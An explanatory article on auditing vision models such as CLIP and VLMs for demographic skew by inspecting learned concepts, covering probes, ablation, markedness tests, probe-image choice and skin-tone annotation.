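# Auditing demographic skew in vision models by inspecting their learned concepts

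## How vision models represent concepts, and why auditors look inside

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a label, a match or a sentence about it. People use these models to sort photographs, check identities and describe pictures, but the models work better for some people than for others. An audit for demographic skew checks whether a model treats some groups of people differently from others. The model may mislabel one group more often, or it may treat one group as its demographic default, meaning the standard case of a general category such as "person" or "hair". Most audits compare a model's outputs across groups. A smaller body of work looks inside the model at its learned concepts. A concept is a property people can name, such as curly hair or dark skin, that may correspond to a pattern in the model's internal numbers.

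### From pixels to activations

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it. These intermediate numbers are the activations. A unit is one element of a layer, a single neuron or channel, and its arithmetic is simple: it multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and, in many networks, replaces a negative result with zero. For a unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$ that receives activations $q$, the activation is

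$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot q + b).$$

During training, a program runs many images through the network, compares the outputs with the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should respond to.

In a convolutional network, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of numbers that are higher where its pattern occurs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Components called attention heads move information between tokens, and each unit has one activation per token.

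Later layers respond to more complicated things than early ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced this in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that names the main object in a photograph. Its early layers detect edges and curves. Later layers combine simpler features to detect objects, such as a dog head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, or a car from windows above wheels.

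Some units in a vision model learn to detect things that no training label mentioned. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including airfields and hangars. Airplanes are not among the labels, but one unit in the last convolutional layer responds to them. Applying a simple threshold to that unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on a separate set of images. A network that has never received a label for skin tone or hair texture could likewise learn to detect either.

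### Why concepts and units do not line up

Vision models often spread a concept across several units, which makes auditing harder than finding a single hair unit and comparing its activations on different people's hair. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) ran images labelled with 1,189 concepts through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and tried to detect each concept both from the best single unit in a layer and from a weighted combination of units. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the single unit for 88% of the concepts, and most of the exceptions had very few example images to learn from. For most kinds of concept, detection kept improving until the combination included about 50 units.

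A single unit can also respond to several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found that about 15% of the units in AlexNet's first layer were each the best single match for 20 or more concepts. This is partly because they had more than ten concepts for every unit in that layer, and a best match can still be a poor one. Looking at what a unit responds to gives better evidence. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether a shared shape explained this, they synthesized images that activate the unit strongly, and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Researchers call such units polysemantic. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) find the same mixing in DINOv2, a more recent vision transformer, and illustrate the problem with a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

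One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1. The next layer spreads its signal over units that mostly respond to dogs. The network rarely has to tell cars from dogs within the same patch of an image, so it can share units between them with little interference. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that polysemantic units can also arise in a network that has enough units for all its features.

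The usual response is to study directions instead of single units. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each unit in a layer. If $h$ is the list of a layer's activations for an image and $v$ is the direction, the reading is the weighted sum $v \cdot h$. Suppose a layer has three units and the direction for curly hair is (0.6, 0, 0.8). An image with activations (5, 9, 0) gives a reading of 3, and one with activations (5, 0, 10) gives 11. The first unit can't separate the two images because its activation is 5 in both. The second unit is the most active in the first image, but its weight is 0, so it doesn't affect the reading. A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 for that unit and 0 for all others. Concept activation vectors, which the testing method TCAV uses, are directions that an auditor fits to labelled images, while sparse autoencoders search for many directions at once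 without labels.

A concept may not have a direction. Barez and colleagues treat linear directions as an approximation that holds in some settings, because many concepts can be read and altered this way, but researchers have also found representations that are plainly not linear. An auditor who finds no unit and no direction for braids therefore can't conclude that the model has no concept of braids.

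### Three kinds of model

An image classifier assigns each image a class from a fixed list. Its last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. The scene network and InceptionV1 are both image classifiers.

CLIP has no fixed list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it from two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn an image and a piece of text into vectors of the same length. They trained the pair on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. At each step they took a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts, and adjusted the weights to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. The measure is cosine similarity,

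$$\cos(u, t) = \frac{u \cdot t}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the image vector $u$ and the text vector $t$ point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To label an image, the user puts each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences and picks the one whose encoding is closest to the image's. This method, called zero-shot classification, takes no extra training. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The original ResNet-50, a classifier trained on those images, was equally accurate.

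CLIP's accuracy depends on how the labels are worded. On ImageNet, using the sentence template instead of the bare label added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 phrasings added another 3.5. CLIP also ranks only the labels it is given, so if a list includes "doctor" and "nurse" but not "surgeon", CLIP has to place a surgeon under another label. The results of an audit therefore always depend partly on the auditor's choice of labels. Because images and text share a space, auditors can use the vector for a phrase like "a woman" as a direction without collecting labelled photographs, though it may not capture what they meant by the phrase.

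A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image, usually with a question, and answers in text. In the common design, an image encoder, often a relative of CLIP, feeds its output into a language model that writes the answer. Bağcı and colleagues showed that changing internal units in one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, can steer its output. If a VLM describes a woman in a white coat as a nurse, the fault may lie in the image encoder or in how the language model tends to word its answers, so it is harder to trace than in a classifier.

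Two examples from CLIP show how hard it is to read a model unit by unit. OpenAI researchers reported in 2021 that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, yet they found no San Francisco unit, and the concept did not break down neatly into units for "California" and "city" either. They also found a unit that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, which they compared to earlier photo-tagging incidents that they consider unacceptable. That unit may encode a racist association, but the unit with cats and cars shows that a network can put two things in one unit without treating them alike in later layers. The activations look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining what the later layers do with those activations.

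### Encoded or used

Information is encoded in a layer if someone can read it from the activations, and used if changing it changes the output. A linear probe tests for encoding with a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input and learns one weight per unit. An auditor might record one layer's activations for a thousand portraits, fit a probe on half of them to predict whether the person wears glasses, and test it on the other half. High accuracy would mean that the layer encodes whether someone wears glasses. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that image classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. A probe cannot show that the network uses the information it encodes, since a layer may contain information that no later layer uses.

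Ablation tests whether a model uses a component to reach its answers. The auditor removes the component, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many images, and observes how the model's answers change. Bau and colleagues did this for the concept of a ski resort. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at recognizing ski resorts. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, but lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the damage was specific to ski resorts.

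Some ablation results are harder to interpret, because removing part of a network can change its outputs for mundane reasons. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes an experiment that removed each of the 144 attention heads of a CLIP image encoder in turn. Some removals improved image-text matching, raising average recall by up to 1.2%. So if an auditor removes a suspect head and the gap between two groups shrinks, the head may have carried demographic information, or removing it may have improved the model's performance in general.

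A matched random control helps separate these explanations. The auditor repeats the same intervention on randomly chosen components of the same kind and compares the effects. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) suspected four of a CLIP encoder's 384 heads of carrying gender bias. They ablated those four and, for comparison, ten random sets of four heads from the same layers. Bau and colleagues instead compared the 20 most important units with the 492 least important. The contrast is striking, but choosing both sets by importance makes it larger than it would be if one set were chosen at random.

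### What error rates leave open

Error rates by group are the standard evidence of skew, and Gender Shades, the 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis systems, relied on them. But they reveal little about its causes. The CLIP model that Yasser and colleagues examined labeled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of male doctors. A direction for gender might contribute to the nurse label. Or the model's concept of a nurse might depend on scrubs, and the women in the test photographs might have worn them more often. Its concept of a doctor might also fit only older people with short hair. These explanations call for different repairs and predict different errors on new photographs. If scrubs are the cause, for instance, the model should correctly label a female doctor wearing a suit and a stethoscope.

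Even a perfect test score does not show which features a model relies on. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give identical outputs on a test while one relies on robust features and the other on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. A test also measures performance only on the images it contains. A face benchmark in which nobody wears a headscarf cannot measure the error rate for people who do, and one that varies skin tone and gender but not hair texture cannot reveal that tightly coiled hair is causing the errors. The images in public benchmarks may also have been in the training data, which would inflate the scores.

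People who inspect concepts hope to fill these gaps. If an auditor can name the concept behind an error gap, she can predict where else the model will fail and test that prediction. She might also find a bad association before it harms anyone. OpenAI has suggested that such tools could help practitioners preempt problems that are hard to anticipate.

It may not be so simple. Inspection usually depends on a finite set of images too. The auditor runs probe images through the model to find out what a unit responds to, and Bağcı and colleagues note that the choice of those images defines which concepts can emerge. If the headscarf is missing from both the benchmark and the probe images, both methods will probably miss it. Inspection also requires access to the activations, which outsiders often lack for a deployed commercial system. Barez and colleagues, whose survey deals mainly with language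 models, call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested. Explanations often cover only part of a computation, and an auditor who finds the right mechanism may still be unable to control the behaviour. Whether inspection can do better on the narrower problem of demographic skew is an open question, and an auditor can test it only after deciding what a skewed concept would look like.

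## Deciding what would count as a narrow default

The complaint that a model "has a narrow concept of hair" can mean four things. It can mean that coverage is uneven, so the model's hair detector responds more reliably to straight hair than to coily hair. It can mean that straight hair is the unmarked default, so the model matches a picture of straight hair to the plain word "hair" but a picture of coily hair to a phrase that names the texture. It can mean entanglement, where the hair detector's output also varies with something else, such as skin tone. Or it can mean that hair affects a decision it shouldn't, such as whether the model labels someone a doctor or a nurse.

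These faults can occur separately. A detector might fire equally often on every texture while the model still explicitly labels only coily hair. So before looking at any activations, the auditor should write down which claim she is testing and what result would count against it.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven coverage | The detector misses more true examples from one group, at similar false-alarm rates | Hit rates and false-alarm rates match across groups, within a margin chosen beforehand |
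| Unmarked default | The plain label beats the specific ones far more often for one group, under several wordings | The groups have similar rates, or the gap comes and goes with the wording |
| Entanglement | The reading changes when only the other attribute changes | The reading stays the same when only the other attribute changes |
| Use in decisions | Altering the concept inside the model changes the output more than matched random alterations do | The output stays the same even though the alteration removed the concept |

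Entanglement is easy to mistake for uneven coverage. If most of the coily-haired people in the test images have dark skin, a low hit rate could come from the skin and not the hair. To separate the two, the auditor needs images of coily and straight hair on both light and dark skin. Even then she has checked only one pair of attributes, and the cause may be one she never thought of. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) changed the colour of one piece of clothing in images of construction workers and nurses whose gender was not visible. In the VLM Qwen2-VL, a pink hat roughly halved the male lean of the model's internal reading for construction workers. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female lean for nurses, compared with blue scrubs. An auditor who tested this model's gender concept on photographs in which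 women wore more pink would partly be measuring the model's response to pink.

### A worked example of coverage

Suppose an auditor has a direction for hair and says that the detector fires when the reading passes a fixed threshold. All the numbers in this example are invented. She runs 200 images of straight hair and 200 of coily hair, and the detector fires on 92% of the first set and 55% of the second. The coverage ratio is

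$$\frac{0.55}{0.92} \approx 0.60,$$

so an image of coily hair is only about 60% as likely to set off the detector. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ images is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.07,$$

or about 7 percentage points on the 55%. The margin on the 92% is about 4 points, and the margin on the 37-point gap between them is about 8. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for this gap, though it could easily explain a gap of 5 points. The formula also assumes 200 independent images. If they show only 20 people, ten times each, the true margin is probably much wider.

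So far the auditor has counted only images that contain hair. A detector that fired on everything would have perfect coverage, so she also has to compare false alarms. Suppose she edits the same photographs to give everyone a shaved head. The detector still fires on 40% of the people who had straight hair, but only 3% of those who had coily hair. That makes the 92% less impressive, because something else in the straight-hair photographs, perhaps a salon background, is raising the readings even without hair.

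A standard way to combine the two rates is to ask how far apart the readings with and without hair are. If both sets of readings follow bell curves of the same width, the distance in standard deviations is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. This gives about 1.7 for straight hair and 2.0 for coily hair. The detector is actually slightly better at telling coily hair from no hair, and the fault lies in applying one threshold to both groups. Had the false-alarm rate been 5% in each group, the distances would have been about 3.1 and 1.8, which is a real loss of sensitivity to coily hair. A product with a single threshold will miss coily hair in both cases, but adjusting the threshold repairs only the first.

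The coverage ratio also depends on the detector's threshold. If the threshold is low enough, the detector fires on every image and the ratio is 1. Reporting the ratio at several thresholds is safer than picking one after seeing the results.

### Measuring what goes without saying

Markedness is an idea from linguistics. English speakers call the male animal a lion and add a suffix for the lioness, so the female is the marked form. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, turned this into a test for CLIP. They encoded the sentence "a photo of a person" and a set of sentences that name a race or ethnicity, such as "a photo of a Black person". A photograph is unmarked by race if the plain sentence is closer to it than every sentence in the set. If $t_0$ is the vector for the plain sentence, $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the vectors for the specific ones and $G$ is a group of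 image vectors, the unmarked rate is

$$U(G) = \frac{100}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\cos(i,t_0) > \max_{k}\,\cos(i,t_k)\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The evidence for a default is the difference in $U$ between groups. One group's rate means little alone, because a change of wording can raise or lower it.

Wolfe and Caliskan tested CLIP on 86,744 photographs from FairFace, where crowdworkers had labelled each face by perceived race or ethnicity, gender and age. When the options were "person" and a set of race or ethnicity labels, CLIP ranked "person" first for 47.9% of White faces, under 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and 5.0% or less of faces in each of the Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino groups. With gender labels instead, it ranked "person" first for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. With age labels, the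 rate was about 58% for people in their thirties, 6.7% for people over 70 and under 1% for children under 10.

The racial gap is very large, but the measure is crude. It records only which sentence ranked first, so a lead of 0.001 counts the same as a lead of 0.05. Some sentences may also tend to score higher than others regardless of the photograph. When Radford and colleagues made CLIP choose among FairFace's racial labels, with no "person" option, it matched only 58.3% of White faces to the "White" label, compared with 91.3% of other faces to theirs. If "a photo of a White person" scores low for most photographs of any kind, "a photo of a person" will easily outscore it.

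### Morphing one face into another

A second study shows how CLIP uses the label "White". In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) tested CLIP for hypodescent, or the one-drop rule, which assigns people of mixed ancestry to the less advantaged parent's group. They took portraits of American volunteers who had stated their own race and used an image generator to morph a Black, Asian or Latino face into a White face of the same gender, producing a series of 21 images in 5% steps. They made 1,000 series for each of six pairings, then used CLIP to compare every image with the two racial labels and with "a photo of a person".

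| Series | Halfway images closer to the non-White label | Correlation of "person" with "White" | Correlation of "person" with the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 89.1% | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Latina–White women | 75.8% | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Black–White women | 69.7% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Black–White men | 53.8% | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Asian–White men | 47.2% | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Latino–White men | 45.2% | 0.64 | 0.33 |

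CLIP followed the one-drop rule clearly for women. Among men, it did so only for the Black–White series, and barely. The Asian–White and Latino–White series for men fell slightly on the other side of 50%. Psychologists who ran similar tests on people had found a stronger effect for men. The halfway point is also a bit arbitrary because it is measured in the generator's internal coordinates, and a human viewer might not see an even blend there. Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge that a generator trained mostly on White faces could distort the others.

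The correlations don't depend on where the midpoint lies, and they are more direct evidence about the default. Across the 21,000 images in each pairing, an image's similarity to "person" correlated much more strongly with its similarity to "White" than with its similarity to the other label. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that White is the default race in CLIP and that the model defines other groups by their deviation from it.

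However, as the faces in a series went from Black to White, their average similarity to "White" hardly changed. Their average similarity to "person" was almost the same number and hardly changed either. Only the score for the other group changed much. So adding "White" to the sentence appears to do very little in CLIP, and two sentences that are nearly equivalent in the model will have correlated scores. If CLIP's typical person looked White, one would also expect the "person" score to rise as the faces became Whiter.

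### The same test on controlled faces

Photographs from the web differ in more than race, and some of those differences matter a lot. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) studied how strongly CLIP associates faces with traits such as "friendly" or "competent". They used CausalFace, a collection of synthetic faces. Its makers began with 100 generated faces and rendered each as an Asian, Black and White man and woman, then varied age, smile, lighting and head pose separately, which gave 18,000 images. For each trait, Hausladen and colleagues measured how much adding the adjective to a neutral sentence changed the sentence's similarity to an image.

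Changing the smile shifted these scores more than changing the age did, and lighting mattered about as much as age. Of all the groups, Black women had the lowest competence scores when frowning and the highest when smiling broadly. In two collections of real photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, the differences between groups were much less clear, probably because smiles, lighting and pose varied freely. An auditor using ordinary photographs could therefore miss a skew, or find one that comes from one group smiling more.

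Hausladen and colleagues also calculated unmarked rates, but they changed the formula to compare "person" only with the label for the face's own group. A White face therefore no longer counted as marked just because the "Latino" sentence came first. The rate for White faces was 51% on CausalFace, 54% on FairFace and 33% on UTKFace. For Black and Asian faces it never exceeded about 4%. The size of the racial gap depends on the images, but the gap persisted when the images and the formula changed.

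The gender gap did not hold up consistently. On the synthetic faces it reversed, with 2.9% of men and 6.6% of women unmarked. On UTKFace, men were again unmarked more often, at 20.8% compared with 11.6% of women. On FairFace both rates were zero, although Wolfe and Caliskan had found 26.7% for men and 15.2% for women in the same collection, using the same version of CLIP and a formula that should, if anything, give lower figures. Hausladen and colleagues left out everyone under 20, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Wolfe and Caliskan had found 8.5% of women in their thirties unmarked. A difference in the wording of the labels seems the most likely cause. Until someone confirms the cause, the evidence that CLIP treats men as the default person is much weaker than the evidence that it treats White people that way.

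### A visual prototype or a habit of captioning

If the racial gap is real, it could mean that CLIP has a visual prototype of a person and that the prototype is White. It could also mean that caption writers leave out a person's race when they consider it the usual case. If they write "a man on a bicycle" for a White man and "a Black man on a bicycle" for a Black man, CLIP's training will pull White faces towards sentences without a racial word and Black faces towards sentences with one. The unmarked rates would then differ even if CLIP had no visual prototype of a person.

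Captioners do mention race less often for White people. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, searched the human-written captions of COCO, a widely used set of photographs. The captions gave the race of people who appeared White 0.03% of the time and of people who appeared Black 0.54% of the time, which is 18 times as often. More than a quarter of the captions that called someone White also mentioned a person of another race. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, but there is little reason to expect captions from the web to mention race more evenly. A similar pattern appears in text without images. *Marked Personas* (2023) reports that when language models describe imaginary people, the words that distinguish White people are mostly plain physical descriptors, while those for other groups set them apart from a White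 norm.

The prototype reading has some support too. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found that LAION-400M, a public collection of image–text pairs similar to CLIP's, has about four times as many people who appear White as people in the next largest group. A model trained on mostly White people might form a White prototype. White faces should then be the closest to "a photo of a person", but on CausalFace, Hausladen and colleagues found that Asian women were the closest of the six groups and Black men the furthest. This result and the flat "person" score in the morphing study count fairly strongly against a simple White prototype. The low score for Black men still needs an explanation, and a captioning habit doesn't obviously provide one.

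Wolfe and Caliskan measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of images from the same group, without using text labels. It was 0.573 for White faces and 0.626 for Indian faces, which they take to mean that CLIP gives less weight to race when it encodes images of White people. This measurement can't rule out the influence of captions, because captions shaped the image encoder during training. Their paper describes White, male and middle-aged people as "more central to the concept of 'person'", but also suggests that CLIP arranges images by the categories that captions use. The age results fit the second explanation well, since hardly anyone would caption a picture of a toddler "a photo of a person".

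The captioning habit therefore looks like the better explanation for most of the racial gap. Training two encoders on the same images, one with the original captions and one with captions that name everybody's race or nobody's, would test this directly. If the gap disappeared in the second encoder, the captions would be responsible.

The distinction affects what harm to expect. A system that uses CLIP to choose a description for each photograph would tend to mention race for a Black woman and omit it for a White man, whatever the cause. An image search for "person" instead ranks many photographs against one sentence. Based on the CausalFace scores, the search would tend to put Asian women near the top and Black men near the bottom, which the 47.9% figure doesn't predict.

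### Evidence from newer models

All three CLIP studies used the same model, ViT-B/32, and no one appears to have published a markedness test on a newer image–text encoder. The result is strong evidence about one old and very widely used model, but still a hypothesis about its successors.

Models that generate text or images provide some indirect evidence. *VisBias* (2025) lists the words that distinguish descriptions of Asian people from descriptions of White men. The word "asian" is on the list for GPT-4V but not for GPT-4o, so even models from one company differ in how explicitly they mark race. Image generators also have defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites earlier research that found Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resemble light-skinned Western men.

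Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested a related default, the gender that four VLMs assign to a person when the image doesn't show it. They generated images of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations. When asked to describe the images, three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender. When asked to guess male or female, all four answered "male" for at least 88% of the hairdressers, an occupation that is 92% female in the United States. But all four mostly answered "female" for makeup artists, so the default did not hold for every occupation.

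Marin-Llobet and colleagues then looked at the activations, scoring each image patch by whether male or female words were closest to it. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the middle layers leaned female, but the lean collapsed towards the end of the network. When the input was only an occupation's name, with no image, the female lean of occupations such as nurse and florist instead grew stronger in the late layers. This makes it hard to attribute the collapse to the language model's associations with the job titles alone. The scores depend on the method used to translate image activations into the space of words, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues have not tested how much the choice of method matters. Still, an auditor who read only the middle layers of these models would wrongly expect them to call a hairdresser a woman.

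For hair, an auditor can adapt the markedness formula by comparing "a photo of a person with hair" with sentences that name straight, wavy, curly and coily hair. She should try several wordings, since the gender result shows that a result from a single wording can be fragile, and report which texture leads for each wording and by how much. She should also compare the textures on their raw similarity to the plain sentence. If straight hair leads on the unmarked rate but not on raw similarity, the model has probably learned how people talk about hair, and its detector may cover coily hair well.

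## Choosing the images that define hair, skin and faces

To find a model's concept of hair, an auditor has to show the model pictures of hair. If most of her pictures show long, straight hair on light-skinned women, the direction she finds will respond best to pictures like those. She will then report a narrow default that came from her probe images, and she can't use this test to determine whether the model also has one.

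### How probe images create a skew

In an invented example, a layer has two units. One has an activation of 2 when hair is visible and 0 when it isn't, whatever the person's skin tone, so the model detects hair correctly. The other has an activation of 4 for light skin and 0 for dark skin.

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to average the activations of the positive examples and subtract the average for the counterexamples. Suppose 90% of the auditor's people with hair have light skin, but only 30% of her people with shaved heads do. The direction is then

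$$v = (2 - 0,\;\; 4 \times 0.9 - 4 \times 0.3) = (2,\; 2.4),$$

and it gives these readings:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| With hair | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Shaved head | 9.6 | 0 |

With a threshold of about 7.8, halfway between the average readings of the two sets, the detector fires on light-skinned people with no hair and misses every dark-skinned person who has hair. If 90% of the counterexamples had light skin too, the direction would be (2, 0), and the detector would ignore skin and make no mistakes. The auditor can therefore fix the detector by changing the counterexamples, without adding any images of dark-skinned people with hair.

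That repair isn't enough if the model detects straight and coily hair with different units. Suppose each unit has an activation of 1 for its own texture and 0 otherwise. If 95% of the positive examples show straight hair, the direction is (0.95, 0.05), and coily hair scores only 0.05. With equal numbers of each texture, both score 0.5.

Real activations are noisier, and auditors usually fit a classifier instead of subtracting averages. A classifier is better at ignoring irrelevant units, but it still gives some weight to anything that helps separate the two sets of images.

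### Assembling the sets

The auditor first chooses the positive examples by deciding what belongs to the concept. For hair, this means deciding which textures and lengths to include and whether braids, locs and wigs count. Four textures, two lengths, two genders, and light and dark skin already make 32 combinations, so 50 people in each would require 1,600 in total.

Counterexamples shape the concept as much as the examples do. Contrasting people who have hair with landscapes will probably give a direction for people rather than hair. Contrasting them with people who have shaved heads is better, but in ordinary photographs most people with shaved heads are men, so the direction may also encode gender. Contrasting coily with straight hair gives a direction for texture, which doesn't help test whether the model detects hair at all.

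The two sets should then match on pose, lighting, background and camera. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared photographs of eight people taken by three devices on the same day. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), faces from one device were on average 21.7 units darker than faces from another. When Cook and colleagues measured skin directly, all of it fell between about 30 and 70, so the difference between the two devices was about half the range they measured.

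Mixing image collections can cause the same problem. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) combines 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people from several sources, of which CASIA Face Africa supplied the most people in the four darkest categories. A direction for dark skin fitted to these photographs could partly detect that source's cameras and backgrounds.

Group sizes limit what the auditor can conclude. In *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a Meta benchmark of about 50,000 people, annotators marked about 19,000 as having straight hair and 458 as having coily hair. For a rate near 50%, 458 people give a usable margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But FACET sorts people into 52 occupations and pastimes, and each has, on average, only about nine people with coily hair.

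Finally, the auditor sets some images aside to test the direction, and these need to show people who don't appear in the images used to find it. Matias and colleagues trained a vision transformer to classify skin tone in ten steps. When they split the photographs at random, so that the same people appeared in both the training and test sets, its balanced accuracy (the average over the ten tones) was 90.5%. On people who weren't in the training set, it was 35.6%. The model had apparently learned to recognise individuals and attach the right label to them. A concept direction has far fewer weights than a transformer, but with 20 people in the probe set it could do this too.

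### How well annotators agree on skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types by how it burns and tans. It began as a scale for White skin, and its two darkest types came later. The Monk scale, named after the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten colour swatches and covers dark skin in more detail. Cook and colleagues had about 1,700 volunteers rate their own skin on both scales and measured it with a colorimeter. Measured colour, together with race and the test conditions, explained about 57% of the variation in Monk ratings and 30% of the variation in Fitzpatrick ratings. For a third scale, which Cook and colleagues built from colorimeter readings, the figure was 61%.

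In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana applied the Monk scale to 1,515 photographs of 19 people. Annotators in the same country agreed closely, with intraclass correlations between 0.86 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The median rating across the five countries was within one step of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people. Ratings still differed systematically between countries. In a smaller test with professional photographers, photographers in India tended to place a person at 3 to 5, and those in the United States placed the same person at 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, especially for difficult images.

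Matias and colleagues found that their annotators chose exactly the same Monk tone only 38.8% of the time, though they were within one step 88% of the time. Yet the reliability coefficient for the same ratings was 0.935. Such coefficients are high when the people being rated differ much more than the annotators' ratings of the same person, and the study used 100 people from each of the ten categories. The coefficient would be lower if the same annotators rated a group in which nearly everyone was a 4 or a 5. An auditor can therefore trust a comparison between tones 2 and 8, but hardly one between 4 and 5.

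Annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Cook and colleagues asked 1,523 people to rate the skin tone of four Black and four White volunteers from their faces. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all placed the Black volunteers about two steps darker on the Monk scale than White volunteers with the same measured skin lightness. Eight faces are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. But if the effect holds more widely, photographs that annotators label dark-skinned will also differ from the rest in facial features and hair, and a direction fitted to them will capture those differences too.

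In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) found that 165 annotators agreed more closely about skin tone when they saw photographs of faces than when they saw patches of skin. They suggest that cues to race may be part of the reason. They also reviewed 50 computer vision papers that label skin tone. Only nine described the labelling procedure, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Four used racial categories as the tones.

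### Measuring colour from pixels

Software can skip the annotators and compute skin colour from the image. It usually works with three numbers: lightness $L^*$, a green-to-red value $a^*$ and a blue-to-yellow value $b^*$. Two common measures are the individual typology angle and the hue angle:

$$\text{ITA} = \frac{180}{\pi}\arctan\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}, \qquad h^* = \frac{180}{\pi}\arctan\frac{b^*}{a^*}.$$

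The first leaves out $a^*$, so it can't measure how red the skin is. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, recommend reporting lightness and hue angle together. They applied both to FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from the web, and found that 53% of the faces were light and reddish while under 5% were dark and yellowish. A light-to-dark scale would have missed the imbalance in hue. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) likewise treats skin tone as a continuous colour.

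A pixel measure of skin tone depends on the camera as well as the skin. Human raters in Cook and colleagues' study compensated for most of the difference between devices, which a pixel measure can't do. This is a serious defect if the auditor wants to know who is in the photograph, but it matters less if she wants to know what the network is responding to, since the network gets the same pixels. A claim that a model fails dark-skinned people needs a label for the person, and the pixel measure can then be used to check whether underexposed photographs explain the failure.

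### Race, identity and hair

Race labels can record how strangers perceive people or how people identify themselves, and the two don't always match. Perceived race suits a test of how appearance affects a model, since appearance is the only information the model has about a person. A claim about how a system treats people who identify as Black or Latino is better supported by self-reported identity.

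*Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, 2021) labels visible features instead of race: skin type, eyelids, nose, lips, hair colour and hair type. An auditor can then compare curly hair on light skin with curly hair on dark skin, which race labels don't allow. But one annotator labelled all 11,654 people, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each, so we can't tell how often a second annotator would have agreed. Yucer and colleagues also merged eight hair textures into straight, wavy and curly, plus bald, so someone studying tightly coiled hair would need the original eight.

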